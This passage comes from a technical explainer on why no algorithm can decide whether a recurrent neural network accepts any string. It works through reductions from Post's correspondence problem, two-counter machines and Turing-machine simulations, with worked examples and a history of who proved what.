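This is possible because, at any given length, strings that are not solutions can't come arbitrarily close to 1/4. In the example, the longest word has three letters, so n pairs spell texts of at most 3n letters. A₁ and A₂ are then multiples of 1/8ⁿ, so A is a multiple of 1/(2 · 8ⁿ), and A(1 − A) is a multiple of 1/(4 · 64ⁿ). The threshold 1/4 is also a multiple of this unit. A string of length n that falls short of the threshold therefore does so by at least 1/(4 · 64ⁿ), and we can safely add any positive amount up to that size.

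The amount (1/256)ⁿ is small enough because 256ⁿ = 4ⁿ · 64ⁿ ≥ 4 · 64ⁿ for every non-empty string. A two-state automaton accepts with this probability. It starts in its final state and, at each letter, stays there with probability 1/256. Otherwise it moves to the second state, which it never leaves.

Another fair coin decides whether to run this small automaton or the product automaton. The result has 18 states and the acceptance probability

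B = ½A(1 − A) + ½(1/256)ⁿ.

For a solution, the first term is 1/8 and the second is positive, so B is greater than 1/8. For any other string, the first term is less than 1/8 and the second is too small to make up the difference, so B is at most 1/8. The string αβ gets 1/8 + 1/131,072. The string α gets ½(55/256 + 1/256) = 7/64, which is about 0.109. Some non-empty string therefore has a probability greater than 1/8 if and only if Post's problem has a solution.

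The same calculation works for any list of pairs if the small automaton stays in its final state with probability 1/4^(L+1), where L is the number of letters in the longest word. In the example, L is 3, so this probability is 1/256.

With 1/512 in place of 1/256, no string in the example could have a probability of exactly 1/8, so the tests > and ≥ would accept the same strings. Rote (2024) obtains the same property differently in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. He codes the two letters as the digit pairs 11 and 12 and reads texts as decimal fractions. He then subtracts the squared difference between the two fractions from a tiny positive number that depends on the length of the first text. The result is positive if the texts are equal and negative if they differ, so it is never 0. When the texts differ, the tiny number must be smaller than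 the squared difference, and the margin can be narrow. For the texts 12 and 1211, the squared difference is 1.21 millionths and the tiny number is about 1.01 millionths.

According to Rote, Nathanaël Fijalkow argued in a 2017 article that no algorithm can decide whether some string has an acceptance probability of at least 1/2, or of exactly 1/2, and inferred that the question for more than 1/2 is also undecidable. This inference is invalid, and the product automata are a counterexample. For these automata, it is undecidable whether some string has a probability of at least 1/4, or of exactly 1/4. But none of them accepts any string with a probability above 1/4, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether any string exceeds 1/4. Fijalkow's conclusion is true for probabilistic automata in general, but proving it requires something like the small added probability.

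### From word pairs to networks

Together, the two reductions prove the undecidability theorem for recurrent networks. An algorithm can take any list of word pairs, recode the words so that they start with 1, build one of the three automata, and convert it into a network. If the list has two pairs, the network needs two hidden units for each state of the automaton, one per letter.

| Test | Acceptance probability | Automaton's threshold | States | Hidden units |
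|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | A | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| ≥ | A(1 − A) | 1/4 | 16 | 32 |
| > | B | 1/8 | 18 | 36 |

In each row, the network accepts some non-empty string if and only if the list has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether networks accept anything under any one of the three tests could therefore decide Post's problem, and so the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The network for the = test is small enough to follow by hand. After the network reads a letter, the four units for that letter hold the probabilities of the combined automaton's four states, and the other four units are 0. The accepting states are the first automaton's final state and the second automaton's start state.

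| String read | First automaton, start state | First automaton, final state | Second automaton, start state | Second automaton, final state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 5/16 | σ(5/16 − 1/2) ≈ 0.45 |
| αβ | 3/32 | 13/32 | 3/32 | 13/32 | σ(1/2 − 1/2) = 1/2 |

The network's output is exactly 1/2 after αβ, and again after every repetition of αβ, but after no other non-empty string.

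In the network for the strict test, the output after αβ is σ(1/131,072), or about 0.5000019. The margin shrinks by a factor of 256 with each further pair. If the shortest solution to a list of pairs is long, the corresponding network accepts a string, but its output is barely above the threshold.

### Who proved it first

Many authors credit the theorem on probabilistic automata to the wrong people, and Rote's survey traces how this happened. Nasu and Honda's 1969 proof uses a long series of lemmas to show that probabilistic automata can recognise more and more kinds of languages, ending with one that encodes the solutions of Post's problem. Each string in this language contains a sequence of pairs and the text they spell, followed by the same information in reverse, so it is a kind of palindrome. Nasu and Honda credited the key ideas of the equality test to H. Matuura, Y. Inagaki and T.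 Hukumura, who had presented them in Japanese in 1968. Nasu and Honda also remarked in a footnote that their main result reduces to a statement in a 1963 paper by Marcel Schützenberger, but Rote could not see the connection.

Azaria Paz reproduced the proof in condensed form in a 1971 monograph, without mentioning Post's problem by name. Paz acknowledged Nasu and Honda only in the notes at the end of the chapter, and Rote found that later authors almost always credit Paz. Also in 1971, Volker Claus published a much simpler version in a German textbook and attributed the proof correctly. In Claus's version, as in Bollig's, the automaton's input letters are the names of the word pairs.

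Claus gave a second proof in 1981, which later authors largely forgot. It represents word pairs by matrices of whole numbers and converts these into probabilities only at the end. Andrey Markov had already used matrix products to represent Post's problem in 1947, when he proved a problem about matrices undecidable. Rote describes this as the first undecidability result outside mathematical logic and the theory of computing.

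The credit to Alberto Bertoni comes from Gimbert and Oualhadj, who attributed to his short 1975 paper the result that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some string with probability exactly 1/2. Bertoni did construct an automaton whose acceptance probability is ½(A₁ + 1 − A₂), but Rote found no statement of the undecidability result in the paper. Bertoni's instances of Post's problem never have a solution, so the answer to the question about 1/2 would always be "no". He used them to prove a different theorem, about isolated thresholds, which are thresholds surrounded by an interval that contains no acceptance probabilities. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still credit the undecidability of the emptiness problem to Bertoni and Paz.

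Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a third, independent proof in 1989. It starts from machines with two counters and produces automata that either accept some string with probability close to 1 or accept every string with probability close to 0.

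## How small and how clear-cut can the undecidable cases be?

The question is undecidable even for networks that aren't enormous, and allowing a tool a small margin of error doesn't make it decidable. Some outputs do come very close to the threshold. In the network for the strict test, the string αβ is accepted with an output of about 0.5000019, and an output of exactly 0.5 would have meant rejection. But such close outputs are not the only reason the question is undecidable.

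According to Rote, every proof in the tradition of Nasu and Honda depends on tiny differences in probability. Condon and Lipton (1989), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, avoided such differences by starting from the halting problem for machines with two counters. Each of their automata either accepts some string with probability above 0.99 or rejects every string with probability at least 0.99, and no algorithm can decide which. The steps below follow the version in Rote's survey, with one small repair.

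### Machines with two counters

A two-counter machine has finitely many states and two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. At each step, it checks which counters are 0. The result and the current state determine the next state and whether each counter goes up by 1, goes down by 1 or stays the same.

Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that two-counter machines can simulate any Turing machine. The tape on each side of a Turing machine's head works like a stack of symbols, and a few counters can store the stacks as the digits of numbers. Two counters can replace these, because one can store the values a, b, c and d as the single number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c · 7^d while the other is used for the arithmetic. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a two-counter machine halts when both counters start at 0.

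Suppose a machine starts in state s with both counters empty, adds 1 to the left counter and enters state t. It then adds 1 to the right counter and enters state u, where it subtracts 1 from the left counter and halts in state H. To record the run, we write the left counter as a block of 0's, the right counter as a block of 1's, and then the state at each step, and we put # at the end of the whole string. The record is s0t01u1H#.

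An ordinary finite automaton can check that such a record has the right format, starts with both counters at 0, follows the machine's rules from state to state and ends in the halting state. But it can't check that the counters change correctly, because they can grow larger than its number of states. It would have to compare the length of each block of 0's with the next, and do the same for the 1's. A probabilistic automaton can make these comparisons by flipping coins.

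### Comparing two numbers by flipping coins

Suppose an automaton reads i letters a followed by j letters b, and we want to know whether i = j. The automaton flips four fair coins as it reads, and for each coin it stores only whether every flip so far was heads.

| Coin | Counts towards | Number of flips | Flips for i = 2, j = 2 | Flips for i = 2, j = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "different" | 2i | 4 | 4 |
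| Orange | "different" | 2j | 4 | 28 |
| Blue | "same" | i + j | 4 | 16 |
| Green | "same" | i + j | 4 | 16 |

Call a coin lucky if all its flips were heads. If the red or orange coin is lucky and neither the blue nor the green one is, the result is "different". If blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is, the result is "same". Otherwise the test is undecided, which is by far the most common outcome for large numbers.

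If i = j, all four coins get the same number of flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If i and j differ, either red or orange gets fewer flips than blue and green, so it is more likely to be lucky. For i = 2 and j = 14, red is lucky with probability 1/16. The probability that blue or green is lucky is just under 1/32,768, about 2,048 times smaller.

This advantage is too small if i and j are close together. The automaton therefore keeps track of i − j modulo 12, and the result is always "different" if i − j is not a multiple of 12. Among unequal numbers, the coins then matter only for those at least 12 apart. For these, either red or orange gets at least 12 fewer flips than blue and green each get. Since either blue or green can produce "same", "different" is at least 2¹²/2 = 2,048 times as likely as "same". Leaving out the cases where both sides have a lucky coin only increases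 this ratio.

In Rote's description, the test is always undecided if i and j are both 0, because the automaton then flips no coins. The proof would then fail for any run in which a counter stays at 0 for a step. We can fix this by counting every block as one letter longer than it is.

The test needs only a fixed number of states, however large i and j are. Rote calculates that a naive version needs 388 states and a more careful one 173.

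### Checking a whole run

Checking the record of a run with m steps takes 2m comparisons, one for each counter at each step. If a counter should have gone up or down by 1, the automaton adjusts the comparison by one letter. Each comparison uses its own coins, but the automaton never has to run more than four comparisons at the same time, so it needs only finitely many states.

The automaton labels the record "correct" if every comparison gives "same", and "incorrect" if every comparison gives "different". Otherwise it gives no label. For the record of a real run, the two labels are equally likely. If a counter is wrong somewhere in the record, "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "same" in the comparison that checks it, and at least as likely as "same" in all the others. The probabilities multiply, so "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

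Judgements are rare. The three-step record above needs six comparisons, and the probability that all six give "same" is about 1 in 298,000.

### Repeating the record

The string must contain the record many times to make a judgement likely. The automaton accepts as soon as it judges one copy "correct". It rejects if it reaches ten "incorrect" judgements first, if the string ends before either happens, or if it finds an error that an ordinary finite automaton could detect.

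If the machine halts, we can form a string by repeating the record of its run. Each judgement is equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect", so the probability that the first ten are all "incorrect" is 1/1,024. With enough copies of the record, the probability that the string ends too early is as small as we like. The automaton therefore accepts some string with probability above 0.99.

If the machine never halts, every record in every string contains an error. Each judgement then has a probability of at most 1/2,049 of being "correct", so the probability that any of the first ten is "correct" is below 0.005. The automaton therefore rejects every string with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm that could tell these two kinds of automata apart would decide the halting problem for two-counter machines.

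We can bring the two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as we like by waiting for more than ten "incorrect" judgements and replacing 12 by a larger number. Rote shows that the automaton needs only two letters, and that every transition probability can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Each original letter becomes a block of 0's and 1's. The automaton needs at most 16 coin flips per original letter, so each block includes 15 extra 0's to let it flip one coin per binary digit.

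Condon and Lipton credited the main ideas to Rūsiņš Freivalds, who in 1981 studied probabilistic automata that can move back and forth over their input. Such an automaton can reread one record as often as necessary, while one that reads only once, from left to right, needs the string to contain copies of the record.

Rote estimates that a run with m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies. For the three-step record, this formula gives 1.3 million, and an exact calculation gives 1.4 million. A ten-step run would need about 8 · 10⁶⁰ copies.

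The gap is in the highest probability that an automaton can reach on any string, which is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01. Some individual strings still have probabilities in between. With about 206,000 copies of the three-step record, for example, the automaton accepts with probability close to 1/2, so 1/2 is not an isolated threshold.

### The gap in a network's output

Bollig's construction turns a two-letter automaton with k states into a network with 2k hidden units. With the threshold 1/2, an acceptance probability of 0.99 gives an output of σ(0.49) ≈ 0.62, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 0.38. Multiplying the output weights and output bias by 20 changes these outputs to σ(9.8) ≈ 0.99994 and σ(−9.8) ≈ 0.00006.

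Each of these networks therefore either outputs more than 0.9999 for some string or outputs less than 0.0001 for every string. No algorithm can decide which, even given that one of the two is true. Allowing a margin of error doesn't help, since a tool that could estimate the upper limit of a network's outputs to within 0.49 would decide the halting problem.

The arithmetic still has to be exact. For a ten-step run, Rote's estimate implies that one copy of the record raises the acceptance probability by about 6 · 10⁻⁶¹. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a network using it would round the increase to 0 and never accept.

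Condon and Lipton's method does little to show how small the networks can be. The number of states depends mostly on the two-counter machine, and Rote describes that number as beyond control. The proofs based on Post's correspondence problem give much smaller networks.

### How many hidden units are enough?

Post's correspondence problem is undecidable even with only five word pairs, so the three automata built from it need only five letters. The automaton for the test = has 4 states and becomes a network with 20 hidden units. The one for ≥ has 16 states and becomes a network with 80, and the one for > has 18 states and becomes a network with 90. For comparison, Chiper and Ionescu's phishing filter has 64 hidden units.

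The weights of these networks depend on the list of word pairs, so there is no limit to how complicated the fractions can be. But the problem can be undecidable even when the weights are fixed. Rote proved in 2025 that for a certain seven-state automaton in which only the starting distribution varies, no algorithm can decide from that distribution whether the automaton accepts any string. The threshold is 1/7, and the result holds for both > and ≥.

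A fixed automaton can be enough for the same reason that one computer can run any program, which is that the program is part of the data. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues found three fixed string-rewriting rules for which no algorithm can decide whether they can turn one given string into another. They converted this problem into lists of seven word pairs. Vesa Halava, Tero Harju and Mika Hirvensalo noticed in 2007 that 13 of the 14 words can be the same in every list, so only the first word of the starting pair has to vary.

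Every solution begins with the starting pair and uses it again only to begin another solution. We can therefore apply that pair's matrix to the starting distribution before the automaton reads anything. The varying word then affects only the starting distribution, and the other six pairs become six letters with fixed matrices.

The abstract of Rote's paper mentions five letters, but the theorem and its proof use six, one for each pair other than the starting pair. The five-letter result is for a variant with six states. Each state in that variant has its own probability of acceptance at the end, and only these probabilities vary.

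The small number of states comes from Rote's way of comparing the two texts. The squared difference between their decimal fractions can be calculated from six numbers: the constant 1, the two fractions, their squares and their product. When we put another pair of words in front of the texts, each of the six new numbers is a weighted sum of the old ones, so a six-by-six matrix can describe the change.

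Rote adds a seventh state to make the rows and columns of these matrices sum to 1, but this makes some of the weights negative. To remove the negative numbers, Rote adds 1% of each matrix to 99% of a matrix whose entries are all 1/7. The acceptance probability is then 1/7 plus or minus a small amount, whose sign shows whether the two texts are equal.

### A fixed network with 42 hidden units

Rote does not discuss neural networks, but we can apply Bollig's construction to the seven-state automaton to get one. The construction makes one copy of each state for each of the six letters, and each copy becomes a hidden unit, so the network has 7 · 6 = 42 hidden units.

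The matrices first have to be transposed, because Rote writes a state's outgoing probabilities in a row and the network needs them in a column. This step is easy to miss because both the rows and the columns of these matrices sum to 1. Without it, the network would simulate the wrong probabilistic automaton.

The weights and biases then follow as before, with 1/7 as the threshold. The starting hidden state contains the starting distribution in the seven units for one letter and 0 in the other 35 units.

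Only the starting hidden state varies. The other 2,101 numbers are fixed: 42 · 48 = 2,016 weights and 42 biases in the hidden layer, and 42 weights and one bias in the output unit. No algorithm can decide from the starting hidden state whether the network accepts at least one non-empty string. The undecidability theorem counts each starting hidden state as a separate network, because that state is part of a network's description.

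These 2,101 numbers exist, but Rote left working out the matrices explicitly as an exercise. The 42 is only an upper limit, since fewer might be enough to imitate the automaton.

The same derivation works for the other automata in Rote's paper:

| Property of the network | States | Letters | Hidden units | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 7 | 6 | 42 | Starting hidden state |
| Fixed weights, two letters | 28 | 2 | 56 | Starting hidden state |
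| Fixed hidden layer and starting state | 6 | 5 | 30 | Output weights |
| At most one accepted string | 6 | 4 | 24 | Hidden and output weights |

Developers often keep the hidden layer of a trained network and train only a new output layer for another task. The network with 30 hidden units resembles this setup. Even if everyone used its hidden layer, no algorithm could decide for every choice of output weights whether the resulting network accepts at least one string.

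The networks with 24 hidden units accept either no string or exactly one, and no algorithm can decide which. If accepting a string counts as a failure, a tester would have to find the only string that causes it.

### Small networks with a wide gap

The networks in the table accept strings by extremely small margins. If a solution uses ten word pairs and spells a text of 50 binary letters, for example, the seven-state automaton accepts it with a probability only about 7 · 10⁻²²⁴ above 1/7.

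In their 2010 paper, Gimbert and Oualhadj also found a way to widen such gaps. Rote's version first moves the old automaton's threshold to 1/2. It then builds a new automaton from two copies of the old one and three extra states, for starting, accepting and rejecting. The input consists of rounds, each containing several strings for the old automaton. One new letter marks the end of each string, and another marks the end of each round.

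At the start of each round, the new automaton chooses the first copy with probability, say, 0.01 and the second with probability 0.99. If it chose the first copy and that copy accepts every string in the round, the new automaton accepts. If it chose the second copy and that copy rejects every string in the round, the new automaton rejects. Otherwise it goes on to the next round. If the input ends without a decision, it rejects.

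If the old automaton accepts no string with probability above 1/2, it is at least as likely to reject all the strings in a round as to accept them all. The new automaton therefore accepts no input with probability above 0.01.

Suppose the old automaton accepts some string with probability 0.51. If a round contains 230 copies of this string, the old automaton is about 9,900 times as likely to accept them all as to reject them all. This outweighs the initial odds of 1 to 99, so the new automaton is about 100 times as likely to accept in that round as to reject. Fewer than one round in 10⁶⁹ leads to a decision, but with enough rounds a decision is almost certain. Adding more copies to each round brings the acceptance probability as close to 1 as we like.

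This method turns an automaton with d states into one with 2d + 3 states and two more letters. Rote applies it to the automaton with six states and four letters, which gives one with 15 states and six letters. The corresponding network has 90 hidden units. With larger output weights, its output is again either close to 1 for some string or close to 0 for every string. However, the hidden weights are no longer fixed, because the new transition probabilities depend on the old automaton's starting distribution and output values. Rote's results therefore give small networks with either fixed weights or a wide gap, but not both.

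It is unclear how much smaller the undecidable cases can get. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable for automata with two states. For three, four or five states, Rote could not prove undecidability under the tests > and ≥, and thinks a proof would need a completely different approach, perhaps a geometric one. Under the test =, four states are enough for undecidability, because the automaton that compares the two texts in Post's problem has four states. None of these results gives a number of hidden units below which the question is decidable for networks, because a network does not have to imitate a probabilistic automaton.

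## Does the result hold for other activation functions and for one-letter alphabets?

The proofs so far need more than one letter because the accepted strings must encode something, such as a sequence of word pairs or the record of a run. If the only letter is U, a string contains no information except its length, but the emptiness problem is still undecidable. The proof for this case builds a Turing machine into the hidden state and uses the letters only to keep it running.

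Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, gave such a simulation for saturated-linear units. Such a unit computes sat(z), which is 0 if z is negative, z if z is between 0 and 1, and 1 if z is greater than 1. Its values stay between 0 and 1, like those in Elman's networks. In 1987, Jordan Pollack had built a universal network that multiplied the values of units together, and he conjectured that such products were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that weighted sums are enough.

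### A stack in one number

The tape on each side of the Turing machine's head is a stack, as in the simulation by counters. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

The network stores each stack as one rational number, written in base 4. The symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, the symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top symbol comes first after the point. An empty stack is stored as 0. A stack with the symbols 1, 0, 1 is stored as 0.313 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

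| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 3/4 becomes 7/16 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 7/16 becomes 55/64 |
| Read the top symbol | sat(4q − 2) | 55/64 gives 1, 7/16 gives 0 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | sat(4q) | 55/64 gives 1, 0 gives 0 |
| Pop | 4q − 2·top − 1 | 55/64 becomes 7/16 |

Base 4 is useful because it leaves gaps between the possible values of q. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. The function sat(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4, where q never falls, so the reading is always exactly 0 or 1.

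Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gap. The fractions 0.0111…1 and 0.1 start with different digits but can be as close together as we like, so a unit with fixed weights can't send them to 0 and 1. The automata for Post's problem could use binary because they only compare two complete texts and never have to read a digit back.

Binary is also enough for a counter. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) stores the number n as the binary fraction with n 1's after the point. Adding 1 replaces q by q/2 + 1/2, which is what U does in the halving network. Subtracting 1 replaces q by 2q − 1, and sat(2q) is 0 only if the counter is 0.

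### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The machine's state and the two stack readings determine whether to push, pop or do nothing. The obvious way to implement this is to calculate all the possible results, multiply the right one by 1 and the others by 0, and add them up. A unit can't multiply two changing values, but here one of them is always a bit. If b is 0 or 1 and q is between 0 and 1, then

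b·q = sat(q + b − 1).

For b = 1 this gives q, and for b = 0 the sum is at most 0, so the result is 0. Bollig's network uses the same kind of gate when a letter cancels the bias of −1.

For a stack that pops if c = 1 and stays the same if c = 0, Siegelmann and Sontag give the rule

new q = sat(sat(4q − 2·top + 3c − 4) + sat(q − c)).

For example, when q = 55/64, the top symbol of the stack is 1. If c = 1, the first inner term is 7/16 and the second is 0, so the top symbol is popped. If c = 0, the first is 0 and the second is 55/64, so the stack does not change.

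The complete network passes its values through four groups of units, so it takes four steps to simulate one step of the machine. Four more units count these steps and hold a halting unit at 0 while the calculation is unfinished. The halting unit first becomes 1 after 4T network steps if the machine halts after T steps, and stays at 0 forever if the machine never halts.

### Letters as clock ticks

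Two ReLU units can replace each saturated-linear unit, because

sat(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Two ReLU units replace the old unit. Both have the same incoming weights, but the second has a bias lower by 1. Wherever the old unit had an outgoing weight w, the first new unit has w and the second has −w. For example, when the old unit's total input z, including its bias, is 1.7, the difference between the new units' outputs is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.

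The network so far runs without input. To turn it into a string classifier, we give it the one-letter alphabet and set the weights from the letter to 0. Each U then advances the calculation by one step. The output unit subtracts 1/2 from the value of the halting unit and applies the sigmoid, which gives about 0.38 before the machine halts and 0.62 when it halts. The network therefore accepts some string under the tests > and ≥ if and only if the machine halts. For the test =, the output unit subtracts 1 instead, so the output is about 0.27 before the machine halts and exactly 1/2 when it halts.

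Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 saturated-linear units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and they called this estimate very conservative. We can leave out 16 of these units because they only handle input and output strings. Replacing each of the other 1,042 with two ReLU units gives 2,084 units. All the weights are fixed, and the only number that varies in the starting hidden state is the one that encodes the stack containing the program and its data.

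| Network built from | Letters | Hidden units | Fixed weights | Wide gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rote's seven-state automaton | 6 | 42 | yes | no |
| Rote's 15-state automaton | 6 | 90 | no | yes |
| A universal Turing machine | 1 | 2,084 | yes | yes |

The gap is wide because the halting unit is exactly 0 or 1. A counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, so a network of this type can also simulate a two-counter machine. The accepted strings are much shorter than in Condon and Lipton's proof. The network accepts a ten-step run after 40 letters, whereas their automaton needs about 8 · 10⁶⁰ copies of the run's record.

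The proof with probabilistic automata is shorter and shows undecidability for a more restricted kind of network. These networks store only a probability distribution, and their ReLU units only switch off the copies for the wrong letters. A one-letter alphabet has no wrong letters, so the ReLU units are not needed for this.

### One-letter automata and the Skolem problem

A one-letter automaton has a single matrix P, and its acceptance probability after n letters is f·Pⁿ·s. The states don't need copies, because there is only one last letter. In the network, the letter cancels the bias and ReLU changes nothing, so the hidden layer just multiplies by P at every step.

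The resulting probabilities form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the terms just before it. The number of earlier terms needed is the sequence's order, which is at most k for an automaton with k states. After subtracting the threshold from every term, the order is still at most k, because the columns of P sum to 1 and so constant sequences satisfy the same recurrence.

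Under the test =, the automaton accepts some string if the new sequence contains a 0. Deciding whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a 0 is called the Skolem problem. Under > or ≥, the automaton accepts some string if a probability exceeds or reaches the threshold, respectively. This leads to the positivity problem of deciding whether all terms of a sequence are positive or, in another version, at least 0.

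Consider the sequence that starts with 1, 1 and continues with uₙ = 2uₙ₋₁ − 5uₙ₋₂:

1, 1, −3, −11, −7, 41, 117, 29, −527, …

The signs keep changing, and although it isn't obvious, no 0 ever turns up. When divided by 5, each term leaves the same remainder as twice the previous term. From the second term on, the remainders therefore repeat 1, 2, 4, 3 and are never 0.

The following automaton encodes this sequence. It starts in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 and 0, and state 2 is its only final state.

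| Next state | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 0 | 7/20 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/20 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/4 |

If we number the terms from u₀, the acceptance probability after n letters is 1/4 + uₙ/(8·20ⁿ). This is 41/160 for one letter and 1/4 − 3/3,200 for two. With the threshold 1/4, the automaton accepts no string under the test =, because no uₙ is 0.

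This works for every linear recurrence sequence of rational numbers. The conversion to probabilities follows Rote's method for the seven-state automaton, but adds two states instead of one. An algorithm for one-letter automata would therefore solve the Skolem problem when the test is = and the positivity problem when it is > or ≥. Conversely, algorithms for these two problems would decide whether a one-letter automaton accepts any string.

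Both problems are still open. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) notes that mathematicians have worked on the Skolem problem for almost 90 years. The Skolem problem reduces to the positivity problem because squaring the terms of a linear recurrence sequence gives another such sequence, whose terms are all positive exactly when the original contains no 0.

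A theorem by Skolem, Mahler and Lech shows that a linear recurrence sequence has only finitely many zeros unless it is degenerate, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. But an algorithm also needs a bound on how far to search for them. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that the Skolem problem is decidable for orders up to 4. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a one-letter automaton with at most four states accepts any string when the acceptance test is =. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) reports that no method is yet known for order 5.

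An algorithm for all orders exists if a strengthened form of the Cramér–Granville conjecture, which concerns gaps between prime numbers, is true. *Twisted Rational Zeros* calls this algorithm impractical and notes that both its termination and its correctness depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm could give a wrong answer, so its output is not an unconditional proof.

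Some partial results do not need such assumptions. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) describes work on universal Skolem sets, which are sets of positions that an algorithm can check for zeros in any linear recurrence sequence. Luca and colleagues constructed the first infinite set of this kind, but it has density zero, so it leaves out almost all positions. Ouaknine and Worrell proved that an algorithm can decide whether all sufficiently late terms are non-negative, provided that the recurrence's characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots.

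In 1992, Siegelmann and Sontag noted that their halting question becomes a Skolem-type problem if the units are linear, and they expected it to be decidable. Even if they were right, it remains undecidable whether a one-letter ReLU network accepts any string. The proof of this depends on units that cut values off, which a linear network can't do.

### Networks with sigmoid hidden units

A saturated-linear unit removes small errors. If an input that should produce 1 is slightly too large, the unit still returns exactly 1. A sigmoid unit never reaches 0 or 1, and every change in its input changes its output, so errors in one part of the network spread to all the other parts.

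Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, nevertheless simulated a universal Turing machine with such units. They used the function 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1, which has values between −1 and 1. Adjusting the weights and biases converts their networks into ones that use the standard sigmoid or tanh, another common activation function.

A sigmoid unit can store a bit approximately by feeding its value back to itself. With a feedback weight of 5, a starting value of 0.5 becomes 0.848, then 0.972, then 0.985, and approaches a fixed point at about 0.9856. A negative starting value approaches −0.9856. But the small deviations from these fixed points would corrupt numbers stored elsewhere if the network used such bits for everything.

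To limit this problem, Kilian and Siegelmann designed an alarm clock machine. It has several clocks that ring at regular intervals and a controller that is active only for a few steps after a clock rings. The controller can delay a clock by one tick, lengthen its period by one tick, or halt. Between alarms, the controller returns to the same resting state, so it stores nothing from one alarm to the next.

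The machine stores a number n by making one clock ring n ticks after a reference clock. Delaying that clock by one tick adds 1 to the number. To compare two numbers, the machine uses extra clocks whose period is one tick longer. These ring one tick later in each cycle, so over many cycles they pass the clocks being compared and record which one comes first.

The network implements each clock with a pair of counters that run up and down. It stores a count v as a value close to 1/Bᵛ, where B is a constant above 2, and multiplies or divides this value by B at each step. The sigmoid is almost a straight line for small values, so these operations are nearly exact. The errors during one cycle form shrinking series, and their total effect on a counter stays below 1%. When the count returns to 0, the stored value settles back to a fixed point near 1, so the errors don't build up from cycle to cycle.

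The result is a network in which one unit rises above 3/4 if the Turing machine halts and otherwise never exceeds 1/4. If we subtract 1/2 from this unit's value, multiply by 20 and apply the standard sigmoid, the output is above 0.99 when the machine halts and below 0.01 at all other times. One-letter strings again serve as clock ticks, so the emptiness problem is undecidable for these networks whether acceptance is tested with > or ≥. However, simulating T steps of the machine can take exponentially many network steps, compared with 4T in the saturated-linear network.

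Kilian and Siegelmann's result does not quite extend the undecidability theorem to sigmoid hidden units, because the theorem requires rational weights and some of their weights are solutions of an equation that involves exponentials. They conjectured, but did not prove, that rational weights are enough, and they only sketched the proof that the errors stay small.

Cabessa and Strozecki (2023) explain in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* that arbitrary real weights make networks more powerful than Turing machines, because the digits of an irrational weight can contain information that no algorithm could produce. Kilian and Siegelmann's result does not rely on such information, because an algorithm can calculate their weights to any precision. The result does require noise-free arithmetic, though, and they describe the construction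 as "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding. Cabessa and Strozecki note that analog noise reduces recurrent networks to the power of finite automata or less.

### Exact tests and Tarski's problem

With sigmoid hidden units, it can be hard to tell whether a network accepts even one given string. The exact check for ReLU networks relies on rational hidden values, but a sigmoid network produces exponentials after the first letter and exponentials of exponentials after the second. We can calculate such a number to as many digits as we like, and enough digits will reveal any difference from the threshold, but no number of digits can prove that the two are equal.

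Suppose two hidden units always have the values σ(1) and σ(−1), and the output unit adds them, subtracts 1 and applies the sigmoid. Since σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1, the output is exactly 1/2 for every string. The network therefore accepts every string if acceptance requires an output ≥ 1/2, and none if it requires an output > 1/2. A numerical calculation could go on forever without ruling out a tiny difference from 1/2. A simple identity proves this equality, but with nested exponentials there may be no obvious identity to look for.

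The strict test > avoids this difficulty if we only want to confirm that a network accepts some string. We can compute the network's output on more and more strings, to more and more digits, and we will eventually detect any output above 1/2. Non-emptiness is therefore still semi-decidable under >. The same procedure fails for ≥ if the only accepted strings have an output of exactly 1/2.

A positive answer to a question that Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s would give an algorithm for all such comparisons. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether a statement about real numbers is true, for every statement built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and "for all" and "there is". His exponential function problem is whether such an algorithm exists if the statements can also contain eˣ.

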